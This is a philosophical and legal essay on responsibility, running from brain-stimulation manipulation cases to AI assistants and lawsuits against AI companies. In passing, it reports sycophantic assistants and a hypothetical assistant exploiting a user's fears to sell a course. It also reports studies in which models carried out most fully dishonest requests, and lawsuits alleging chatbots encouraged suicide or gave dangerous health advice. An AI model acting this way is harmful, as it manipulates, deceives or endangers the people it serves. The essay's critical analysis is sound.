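A thought experiment by Frankfurt led Fischer and Ravizza to focus on the process behind a choice. A neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain, ready to intervene if Frank is about to make a choice the neuroscientist dislikes. Frank makes the choice the neuroscientist wants on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Frank could not have chosen otherwise, but he still seems responsible, because he deliberated exactly as he would have with nobody watching. Fischer and Ravizza therefore ignore the idle neuroscientist and ask how Frank's own deliberation would have responded to different reasons.

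Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to recognise reasons for acting otherwise and to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. A gambler must see an intelligible pattern of reasons to stop, including some moral ones. If he thinks that owing a month's rent counts against another bet, he should think that owing three months' rent counts more. But it is enough if at least one strong reason would make him stop.

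Mele objects that this is too easy to satisfy. He imagines a man whose agoraphobia keeps him from his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. The man responds to one strong reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. It would be equally harsh to blame a patient with an impulse control disorder for gambling just because he would stop if someone pointed a gun at him.

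On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a process becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for it. She has to see that her choices affect what happens, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and base these beliefs on evidence. Most people do this while growing up, without noticing. A person cannot have taken responsibility for a process that a surgeon secretly installed the night before. But a patient who knows how her stimulator affects her and keeps using it may make its effects her own in this sense.

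Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, imagine a grandmother with Parkinson's disease who can adjust her stimulation by thought. Strong stimulation steadies her hands but impairs her speech. While driving, she turns it down to scold her grandchildren, sees debris on the road and can't turn it up fast enough to avoid a crash. She has trained with the device for weeks and should know that it takes several seconds to respond, so she is to blame much as a driver who looks at her phone would be. In another scenario, a clinician has lowered her maximum setting by mistake, and her hand shakes as she pours her husband's coffee, burning him. She has done nothing wrong, because she had no reason to expect the shaking.

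Stimulation can improve or impair a person's ability to respond to reasons. Beeker and colleagues argue that most people with severe depression can still choose autonomously but may lack the energy to carry out their choices. A treatment that restores that energy makes them more autonomous. The Dutch patient who became manic could move again but lost his judgement, and Richter quotes a passage describing him as "not legally accountable" in that state. Stimulation can also alter what people see. Scientific American's *It’s Not My Fault, My Brain Implant Made Me Do It* mentions a patient who saw his doctors turn into Italian chefs. Someone who acts on a hallucination may fail the knowledge condition even if he has full control of his movements.

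Roskies rejects a single scale of agency because the same current can help one ability and harm another. She suggests measuring motor control, attention, impulse control and other dimensions separately, then weighting them by what the patient values. This weighting makes sense for choosing a treatment, but it would be a poor way to assign blame, because a man doesn't become less responsible for hitting someone by caring more about walking than about self-control. We need to know whether he had the abilities he needed to avoid that particular act.

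Whether someone is to blame for what he does after losing self-control depends partly on whether he was at fault for losing it. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) imagine Carl, whose stimulator relieves his tremor but makes him hypersexual. Knowing this, he switches it on only at home. A hacker turns it on while he is running errands in town, and he sexually harasses someone. If Carl had switched it on in town himself, he would be to blame for taking the risk, like a drowsy driver who doesn't pull over. But he took every reasonable precaution, so he has a good excuse if the urge overwhelmed his self-control. The hacker deserves blame, but Carl's excuse would be just as good if a shop's faulty security gate had switched the device on.

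### Implanted values

Mele's cases are harder than Carl's because the person keeps her self-control. In one, Chuck enjoys killing people. He had mixed feelings about his cruelty when he was younger, but he deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she thinks it over, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. De Marco and Cyr (2024) observe in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* that many people blame Chuck for his killings but not Sally for hers, although the two may reason equally well at the time.

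Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a much larger conclusion. His target is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes made it inevitable. In his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal gain. Each time, Plum endorses his desire, responds to reasons and acts in character, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. Only the history changes:

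- Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by radio, and press a button that makes his reasoning selfish just before he decides.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
- His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- Nobody manipulated him, and his selfish reasoning is the inevitable result of ordinary causes.

Most people don't blame Plum in the radio case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that, in every case, causes beyond Plum's control settled what Plum would do.

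In *Is punishment backward?*, Zawadzki (2023) applies this kind of scepticism to patients with DBS. He argues that we should not use anyone's free will to justify punishment, and that a patient's self-control and grasp of reasons should matter only for deciding how to protect the public and treat the patient. Those abilities would still separate Carl, who needs a more secure stimulator, from the hacker, whom the authorities may have to restrain.

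Compatibilists can reply that Plum is responsible. Michael McKenna starts from the ordinary case. If a selfish man with a normal history is to blame for murder, and no difference between neighbouring cases matters, then Plum is also to blame when neuroscientists control him by radio. Plum must still be able to think, hesitate and respond to reasons to meet the compatibilists' conditions, so this conclusion is less absurd than it would be if he were a puppet. Frankfurt accepted a similar conclusion, holding that a person is responsible for what she does with a new character even if someone else gave it to her. This implies that Sally is as guilty as Chuck, which is hard to believe because she was kind when she went to bed.

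Other compatibilists reply that manipulation differs from ordinary causes, but they disagree about how. Mele and others point to bypassing, influence that changes a person's choice without going through their own weighing of reasons. Chuck shaped his own values, whereas the psychologists replaced Sally's while she could not examine what they were doing. Bypassing also explains why many people would excuse Natalie, a kind woman whom an electromagnetic storm changes overnight in the same way as Sally.

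Bypassing can't always be an excuse, because it probably happens to everyone daily. Mele imagines a man who has resolved to give up snacks but gives in to about one urge in twenty. If someone caused one of those urges by flashing the word "snack" too briefly for him to notice, it would be odd to blame him less for eating a biscuit.

Mele therefore reserves the full excuse for extreme cases. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) reports that Mele's condition requires, among other things, that the new values are very recent and that the old ones would have prevented even a desire to do such a thing. The person must also have no alternative, or only one that comes from implanted values too. Sally meets this condition, but few DBS patients would, and someone who has spent an evening talking to an AI assistant would not. Less extreme changes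 might reduce blame without removing it.

Some philosophers, including Gideon Yaffe and Robyn Repko Waller, think the manipulator makes the difference, though neither of their views excuses Natalie. Yaffe argues that indoctrination leaves a person fewer possible lives than bad luck does, because the indoctrinator will notice if she strays from the plan and push her back. De Marco and Cyr reply that Sally would still seem blameless if her psychologists died as soon as they finished. Waller proposes that a person deserves less blame for an act if somebody else intended it and brought it about by intervening. On this view, a man is less to blame for eating a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it, which is hard to accept unless the reduction is tiny.

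Focusing on the manipulator works better in the case of Ernie. A goddess designs him as an embryo so that he will perform a certain act 30 years later. He grows up normally, so nothing has bypassed his reasoning, yet many people think he is less responsible than a man with the same life and no designer. But our reactions to an all-knowing goddess are weak evidence about real influence, and adults who consult an assistant are more like Sally, because they already have values that the assistant could change.

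Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman propose a test of responsibility for DBS patients that requires neither a manipulator nor bypassing. Adapting Christman's test of whether a desire is a person's own, they hold that a patient is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she is competent and would not feel alienated from it after long reflection on how she got it. De Marco objects with the example of Sadie, a generous woman in whom a surgeon secretly implants miserliness. The surgeon also weakens her aversion to such meddling, so she would resent the operation if she learned of it but would not mind being a miser. Sadie passes the test, but she seems less to blame than someone who became a miser without interference. De Marco thinks this is because the surgeon bypassed her control over her own mind. The bypassing would not have been complete if she had known about the operation and agreed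 to it. Most DBS patients have done both, at least for the effects their doctors warned them about.

A manipulator can also remove a person's attitudes. De Marco (2021) argues in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* that theories based on how people acquired their attitudes need revising to cover this. Suppose the psychologists had erased only Sally's compassion, and she had then killed George out of an old dislike. She would have acted on her own dislike, but without the compassion that had always kept it in check.

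### Is the brain special?

Sally's psychologists might have used electrodes, drugs or months of clever talk. Under Neil Levy's parity principle, the choice between them doesn't matter in itself. Levy draws on the idea that people think partly with things outside their heads. A man with a failing memory may rely on a notebook as other people rely on their brains. Secretly altering the notebook would then harm him in much the same way as altering his memory. So an intervention is not worse merely because it happens inside the skull. Levy accepts that some interventions may be better than others. If talking therapy helps a patient understand why she is unhappy, that understanding may make it better than a pill.

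Roskies also notes that direct interventions are hard to define. In some ways a drug acts on the brain more directly than a magnetic coil next to the head, though people tend to think of the coil as brain stimulation and the drug as medicine.

Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that the difference matters. They call an influence indirect if it reaches the mind through the senses, as speech does, and direct if it changes the brain in some other way. A person who hears an argument can doubt it or compare it with what she already believes, but an electrical pulse gives her nothing to assess. They want the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination, which would strongly protect people against direct interventions they have not agreed to. It would leave more room for influence through speech, because people must tolerate one another's attempts to persuade them.

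*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* gives an example that supports the view that the means of influence matters. A person with a closed-loop stimulator for depression goes to a dear friend's funeral. The device detects a drop in mood and counteracts it, so the mourner does not feel very sad and says something inappropriate. Grief is a reasonable response to a death, but the device reacts only to a brain signal, whatever the reason for the sadness. A relative who tried to cheer the mourner up would at least know about the funeral, and the mourner could ask him to stop.

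Pugh mentions the related idea that changes caused directly by stimulation may deserve more concern than indirect ones, such as those from suddenly being well. This is plausible, because a patient adjusting to good health can usually see what she is adjusting to.

Words can also bypass judgement, as the subliminal snack messages do, and a patient may have excellent reasons for wanting an electrode. Levy seems right that bypassing judgement is equally bad either way. Bublitz and Merkel are right that it is far more common with electrodes, which is a good reason for a stricter law on them. Society would lose nothing of value by banning secret brain stimulation, but a ban on persuasive speech would restrict teachers, doctors and friends.

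### Implants that only warn

Frederic Gilbert has studied implants that predict epileptic seizures. These implants are a useful middle case because their electrodes are inside the skull, but they influence the patient through advice. In the first trial, electrodes recorded patients' brain activity, and a coloured light on a hand-held unit showed whether the risk of a seizure was high, moderate or low.

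This implant is less troubling than one that produces an urge, because the patient can weigh the warning against everything else she knows. Being inside the head is therefore not what matters. Gilbert argued in 2015, however, that relying too much on such a device could threaten a patient's autonomy. Many patients can't feel a seizure coming, so they can check the light against little except its past record. If a light that had always been reliable wrongly showed a low risk and a patient then had a seizure while swimming, she could hardly blame herself for trusting it.

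Suppose a woman has obeyed the light on a device every day for two years, taking a pill whenever it turned red. An automatic pump that released the drug at the same moments would have had the same effect. But if her doctor phoned to say that the device was faulty, she would stop taking the pills, while the pump would keep releasing the drug. She can therefore follow advice every time and still respond to reasons. She would have given up her judgement only if she kept obeying the light after the call.

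An advisory implant also makes it easier for a patient to tell her own contribution from the device's. A woman who sees a red light and cancels her swim knows what the light contributed. In *Modulating Agency*, Brown (2019) reports that some people with stimulators for depression or OCD have trouble telling whether their actions are their own or side effects, and describes them as having to develop a partnership with the device in order to act. People who ask an AI a single question can usually tell what it contributed, but after months of conversation they may find it as hard as Brown's patients do to say which thoughts were theirs.

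### Four ways to sell a course

Meier and D'Sa distinguish treatments that affect whether a patient can make decisions from treatments that affect which option the patient chooses. AI assistants mostly affect which option people choose, so their users can rarely be excused, as the manic Dutch patient could, for being unable to make decisions. How much the influence excuses them depends on how it works.

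Suppose Nadia, the payroll worker who wants to design gardens, has promised to lend her sister £6,000. She breaks her promise by spending the money on a course her assistant recommended. The table compares four ways the assistant might have persuaded her.

| What the assistant does | Bypassing | Concealment | Resistibility | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open argument:** sets out the course's job prospects and its drawbacks | None | None | High, because she can check the claims and disagree | As long as she finds the argument convincing |
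| **Flattery:** tells her that she has a rare gift | Partial, because the pleasure does some of the work | She sees the praise, but not that anyone would get it | Lower, because she wants it to be true | May build up over months |
| **Hidden commercial aim:** ranks the course first because the college pays for this | Little, because she weighs reasons, but from a biased selection | She doesn't know about the payment | High once she knows, low before | Until she finds out |
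| **Personalised appeal:** tells her late at night that timid people miss such chances, using her known dread of being timid | Substantial | She may not realise that her fear shaped the message | Low at the time, higher the next morning | The urge passes, but she may have signed a contract |

If an open argument persuaded Nadia to break her promise, she is fully to blame, and flattery would hardly lessen that blame. The sycophantic assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested made people surer that they were in the right, so praise might well have made Nadia surer of her talent. But even real talent would not have entitled her to spend money she had promised to someone else.

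The hidden commercial aim gives Nadia a better excuse, but only for believing that the course is the best one. She isn't to blame for that belief, because she can't allow for a payment she doesn't know about, and few participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. She knew about the promise all along, though, and concealment excuses people only for wrongs that the hidden fact would have helped them to see. If the assistant had misreported an email and told her that her sister no longer needed the loan, she would have had a good excuse for spending the money.

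The personalised appeal is the most like brain stimulation. It produces an urge when Nadia is tired without giving her a new reason to take the course, much as the subliminal messages do in Mele's example. She could still have closed the laptop and slept on it, so she keeps most of the blame, though perhaps less than if she had decided calmly over breakfast. She would have been about as much to blame if an electrode had given her an equally strong urge with as little warning. DBS patients sometimes have better excuses because the current can produce far stronger urges or moods than any message is likely to produce. Researchers have so far found only a small effect from giving an assistant personal information about its user, but nobody had set that assistant to exploit a weakness.

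How long an influence lasts affects responsibility in two ways. A lasting change can lead to more harm, but it also gives the person more time to examine it. Sally killed George within a day. If she had lived with her new values for ten years, with many chances to question them, she would be more to blame for a murder in the tenth year. Similarly, a late-night message may help explain why Nadia signed the contract, but not why she still hasn't told her sister a month later.

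### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Most people would call the personalised appeal manipulative but not the open argument. On one common account, manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. That definition fits the late-night message better than the paid ranking, which works through Nadia's reasoning by giving her a biased selection of facts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Their account fits the ranking better, but it does not easily cover manipulation that everyone can see. A father may say "after all I've done for you" to a daughter who knows what he is doing and gives in anyway. Some philosophers regard cases like this as pressure short of coercion.

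Robert Noggle's account of manipulation covers both the ranking and the father. He thinks a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator himself considers faulty, such as guilt that he knows the other person has no reason to feel. This requires an intention. The college that pays for its ranking has one, but there may be none behind the assistant's flattery, because a company that trains an assistant on users' ratings can make it flatter them without anyone wanting it to. In that case, the flattery is manipulation on Noggle's account only if the assistant has beliefs and aims of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems do.

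Michael Klenk's account is less demanding because it doesn't require a manipulator to want the other person to make a mistake. On his view, people manipulate when they try to influence someone without caring whether their method shows her good reasons. This comes close to describing an assistant whose training rewarded replies for pleasing people. But we normally accuse someone of not caring only if he could have cared, so the accusation may fit the company better than the assistant.

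Nadia's responsibility hardly depends on who is right about this. Natalie has as good an excuse as Sally, though no one set out to change her. Flattery also distorts Nadia's judgement to the same degree whether a marketing department planned it or it emerged from training. Intention matters more to what she can complain about. If the college paid for the late-night message, she can complain that it used her fear to get her money. If nobody planned the message, she can still complain that the company should have noticed what its assistant was doing.

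## When AI advice leads to harm, who is responsible besides the user?

Nadia was at fault for breaking her promise to her sister, but the company may also be at fault for its assistant playing on her fears late at night. *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* (Cabrera and Carter-Johnson, 2021) lists the people who might have to answer for what a patient with deep brain stimulation (DBS) does, including the patient, the engineers, the manufacturer, the surgeon and the neurologist who programmed the device. With an AI assistant, the candidates include the company that trained the model, a business that built a product on it, anyone who paid to have something recommended, and a professional who passed the answer on to a client.

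### How people divide the blame

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, but an AI system greyed out some it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four or two actions, or only accept or reject a single one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

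Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those with more options, and thought they had known less and done less to cause it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-option group did not blame the developer more, and all the groups rated the developer about the same. The paper's abstract reports no difference in how participants rated the AI, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. Either way, the evidence that judgements of the AI changed was much weaker than the evidence that participants' judgements of themselves did.

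Removing options made people more accurate only when a single option was left. The human supervisor therefore contributed least in the safest design. A company that wanted someone to blame might be tempted to add a second, useless option. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as human oversight.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 people, in which participants held a person more responsible for a mistake when that person's partner was an AI system rather than another human. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member had made the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility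 when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being that person. They also thought the AI had less freedom to decide, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it.

The scale divided responsibility between the two team members, so participants could blame the person more only by blaming the partner less, and they could not blame the bank or the developer. They may have thought that software deserves less blame than a colleague would. The results therefore don't show that people who work with an AI accept more blame than they would for the same mistake made alone. The researchers also did not preregister their predictions.

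People can also use a machine to distance themselves from wrongdoing. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants were paid according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Among those who had to let a machine report for them, about 75% were honest when they told it exactly what to report for each roll, about half when they chose the data that trained it, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

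In a later experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and they did not detectably ask for more cheating from machines than from people. Many human agents refused to cheat, even though they would have earned more by complying, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the fully dishonest requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. These models are now old, and adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the cheating. But someone who delegates to a machine may still lose the check that a colleague's reluctance to cheat would have provided.

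### Feeling responsible and being responsible

None of these experiments shows who is actually responsible. On the drone's last flight, participants with six options felt more responsible for the crash than those with one, though neither group could have prevented it. In the die-roll experiment, participants probably felt less responsible than they were. A man who turns the dial to "maximize profit" may tell himself that the machine did the lying, but he kept the money, and the machine could raise his profit only by misreporting the rolls.

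The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way a bystander would not, and we might think badly of him if he shrugged it off. Still, nobody should blame him for the accident. The same is true of a woman who checks an assistant's medical advice as carefully as anyone could, passes it on to her father, and then learns that it harmed him.

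Studies of blame therefore measure how people react, which helps predict what a jury might do. To judge whether that reaction is fair, we have to ask what each person and company involved knew and could control.

### Gaps and scapegoats

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold manufacturers and operators responsible because they can predict or control what a machine does. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, perhaps nobody can predict or control it, and blaming anyone would be unfair. Sycophancy looks like an example, since it can arise without any engineer intending it.

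The gap is narrower than it looks, because people who release a machine they can't predict have chosen to release it. They may be at fault in the way the drowsy driver is. They need to foresee only the kind of damage, not the exact sentence that causes it. After years of published experiments and lawsuits, it is now hard to believe a company that says it didn't know about sycophancy. A gap could remain where an assistant causes a kind of harm that careful testing would not have found. Somebody may still have to pay for that harm, even if nobody is to blame for it.

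Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will land on whichever human is nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, reacted wrongly. The aircraft's design and the pilots' training had helped to create the situation in which they made those mistakes. An office worker who has to approve several hundred AI decisions an hour could be in a similar position.

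People may also deserve less credit than blame for AI-assisted work. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that people earn credit through skill and effort, so someone who gets a fine essay from a one-line prompt deserves little of it. People can be blamed for mere carelessness, such as publishing a false accusation that an AI wrote. Michae Ngaire Win received only a small reduction in her sentence for her AI-assisted apology letter, but if it had insulted her victims, the judge would surely have held that against her.

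In 2024 some of the same researchers tested these intuitions on 1,802 people in four countries. Participants generally gave users more credit for good text if the model had been trained on the user's own writing. Such training made no significant difference to how much they blamed users for harmful text, with a partial exception in China.

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that blame is not a fixed amount that people have to divide. If two men together set fire to a cabin that they know is occupied, neither is less of a murderer because the other took part, even though either could have done it alone. Compensation does have to be divided, since a victim should not recover the same loss twice and courts have to settle who pays what. Participants in the bank experiments had to divide responsibility more like compensation, because every point they gave the human came off the partner's share.

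### When a free choice breaks the chain

An intervening act is a free and informed choice by another person that breaks the legal chain of causation between a first actor and a harm. In the leading English case, R v Kennedy (No 2), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but in 2007 the House of Lords quashed the conviction because Bosque had freely chosen to inject himself, knowing what the syringe contained.

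The Lords said that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. They recognised exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, and for choices made under duress or because of deception or a mistake.

Those exceptions cover many of the worst cases involving AI. A woman who stops taking her medicine because an assistant wrongly told her it was safe to do so does not break the chain of causation, because she was mistaken about the one fact that mattered. Nor does a child or a deluded man, because the judges described an adult of sound mind. But a man who asks an assistant for arguments in favour of a robbery and then commits one does break the chain.

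In Commonwealth v Carter, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for her part in the suicide of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. Carter was 17 in 2014 when she encouraged Roy to kill himself. He had begun to do so in his truck but became frightened and got out, and she told him by phone to get back in. The judge relied on that instruction and on her failure to call for help. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, accepting that her pressure on a vulnerable young man had overcome his will, so his own act did not excuse her.

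*The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) discusses the Carter case as a sign that courts can treat words almost as a murder weapon. That reads a lot into the case, because Carter knew what was happening at the other end of the line, whereas nobody at an AI company is normally following a user's conversation. Prosecutors would have to show that people at the company had been reckless earlier, for example by releasing a model despite alarming test results. England has a separate offence of encouraging suicide. Prosecutors there don't have to prove that the encouragement caused a death, but they do have to prove intent, which seems to be missing when a chatbot produces the words.

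Civil courts are less willing to treat a person's own choice as removing everyone else's liability. In Reeves v Commissioner of Police (1999), a prisoner whom a doctor had found to be of sound mind killed himself in a London police cell. The police knew he was a suicide risk and had not taken proper precautions. The House of Lords held them liable, because a duty to guard against an act would be worthless if the act itself cancelled the duty. It also held the prisoner partly responsible, so his family received half of the damages. If courts decide that AI companies owe users a similar duty, a user's own choice might reduce the damages a company owes without removing its liability. However, an AI company does not have the control over its users that the police had over the prisoner.

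### Professionals who trusted a false answer

Courts have had little sympathy for lawyers who relied on AI. In the New York case Mata v. Avianca, two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In 2023 he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He especially criticized the lawyers for standing by the decisions after the court questioned them.

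In a 2025 case in the English High Court, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for about £90 million, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited in the court papers did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research, and they referred the solicitor to his regulator.

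An ordinary user can sometimes say that she had no way of knowing the answer was false, but a lawyer can look the case up in a few minutes, and clients pay lawyers partly because they can't do this themselves. A doctor who copied a dose from an assistant without checking it would be in much the same position. However, these rulings don't show that the company behind the tool was blameless, because the courts had to decide only what the lawyers should have done.

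A business may also be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another part of Air Canada's website.

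Inland Fireworks lost its chance of a review after ChatGPT gave it a wrong email address. Its position was weaker than Moffatt's because he had asked the airline about the airline's own rules, while Inland had asked a general assistant for somebody else's email address, which the regulator could have given it correctly.

### Parkinson's drugs and the duty to warn

Courts have already held drug makers liable for products that changed what people wanted. Gary Charbonneau, a Minnesota man with Parkinson's disease, began to gamble compulsively while taking Mirapex, a dopamine agonist. He sued Boehringer Ingelheim and Pfizer, which marketed the drug, for failing to warn adequately. In 2008 a federal jury awarded him more than $8 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. In 2012 an appeal court in Rennes, France, ordered GlaxoSmithKline to pay about €197,000 to Didier Jambart, who had become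 addicted to gambling and sex while taking its drug Requip. He had stopped taking it in 2005, before its leaflet mentioned such effects.

The patients' choice to gamble did not free the drug companies from responsibility in these cases, because gambling was the very harm that a warning could have helped to prevent. This holds even though a criminal court would call the choice voluntary. A patient who knows about the risk can ask his wife to watch the bank account, and his doctor can lower the dose when the first large bets appear. Without a warning, he may believe for years that he has simply become weak.

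The comparison suggests that an AI company could be liable for failing to mention a known tendency of its product, even if every harmed user had acted voluntarily. But in the United States, a drug maker usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, and the doctor can then watch for trouble. Most people who use an assistant have nobody in that role. Users who are becoming deluded must read the warning and apply it to themselves just when their judgement is failing.

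The evidence of causation is also stronger for dopamine agonists than for chatbots. Doctors had seen patients start gambling while taking one of these drugs and stop when they came off it, though not in every case. Frances and colleagues expect chatbot companies to argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. The medical reports so far can't rule this out for most patients.

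### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Most of the American suits against OpenAI are still at an early stage. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, the family must prove that the product was defective and caused the death, but not that the company was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

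In February 2026 the court in San Francisco coordinated twelve such cases, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The lawyers' motion discussed eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

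Two newer suits are about health advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In the other suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If that is true, she based her choice on a serious mistake, and it would be hard to call it informed. OpenAI could still argue that she should have asked a doctor.

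The people who died were not always users. Lawyers for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whom her son Soelberg killed in Connecticut, point out that she never used ChatGPT and, as Collins and colleagues report, "had no ability to protect herself from a danger she could not see". So OpenAI can't say that she misused the product or ignored a warning. It could say that her son's act broke the chain of causation, but if he was as deluded as the suit alleges, his choice was not free and informed as the judges in Kennedy's case required.

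A separate federal suit concerns Soelberg's own suicide. In April 2026, a judge ruled that the ongoing state case was not enough reason to halt it, according to Daily Journal (2026). The procedural ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the Florida State University shooting. The company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specific the prediction needed to be, since OpenAI could hardly have predicted this man's crime but could predict that some violent people would use its product. The outcome may depend on what he told ChatGPT and whether the company's systems could have detected it.

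State governments have avoided much of the argument about individual users by focusing on OpenAI's safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, following one by Florida in June. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. If a company has made misleading claims about safety, the wrong lies largely in the claims themselves, so a state may not need to prove exactly what caused each death.

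In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and let claims about defects in the app proceed as product liability claims. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision and no jury decided whether the company was to blame.

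Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In an American bankruptcy, suits against the company normally stop and people with claims compete with its other creditors. A family suing the company could therefore receive very little even if it was responsible for the harm.

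Companies have argued in their defence that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, should also cover chatbots. The argument looks weak when the company's own model wrote the text, but no appeal court has settled it in these cases. Frances and colleagues also consider undue influence, a legal doctrine that applies when one person dominates another so much that the other's decision is no longer freely made. They doubt that it fits, because the dominant party must benefit and a chatbot seems to gain nothing. The company might benefit, though, if a dependent user keeps paying for a subscription.

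### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health.

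A family on its own would find it very hard to prove a defect in a large AI model. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

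The directive comes close to Zimmerman's view of shared responsibility. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability to the victim, but a court may reduce or remove that liability if the victim's own carelessness contributed. If a case like Soelberg arose in Europe, and the mother's family proved that the product was defective and caused her death, the son's part in the killing would not reduce what the company owed for it.

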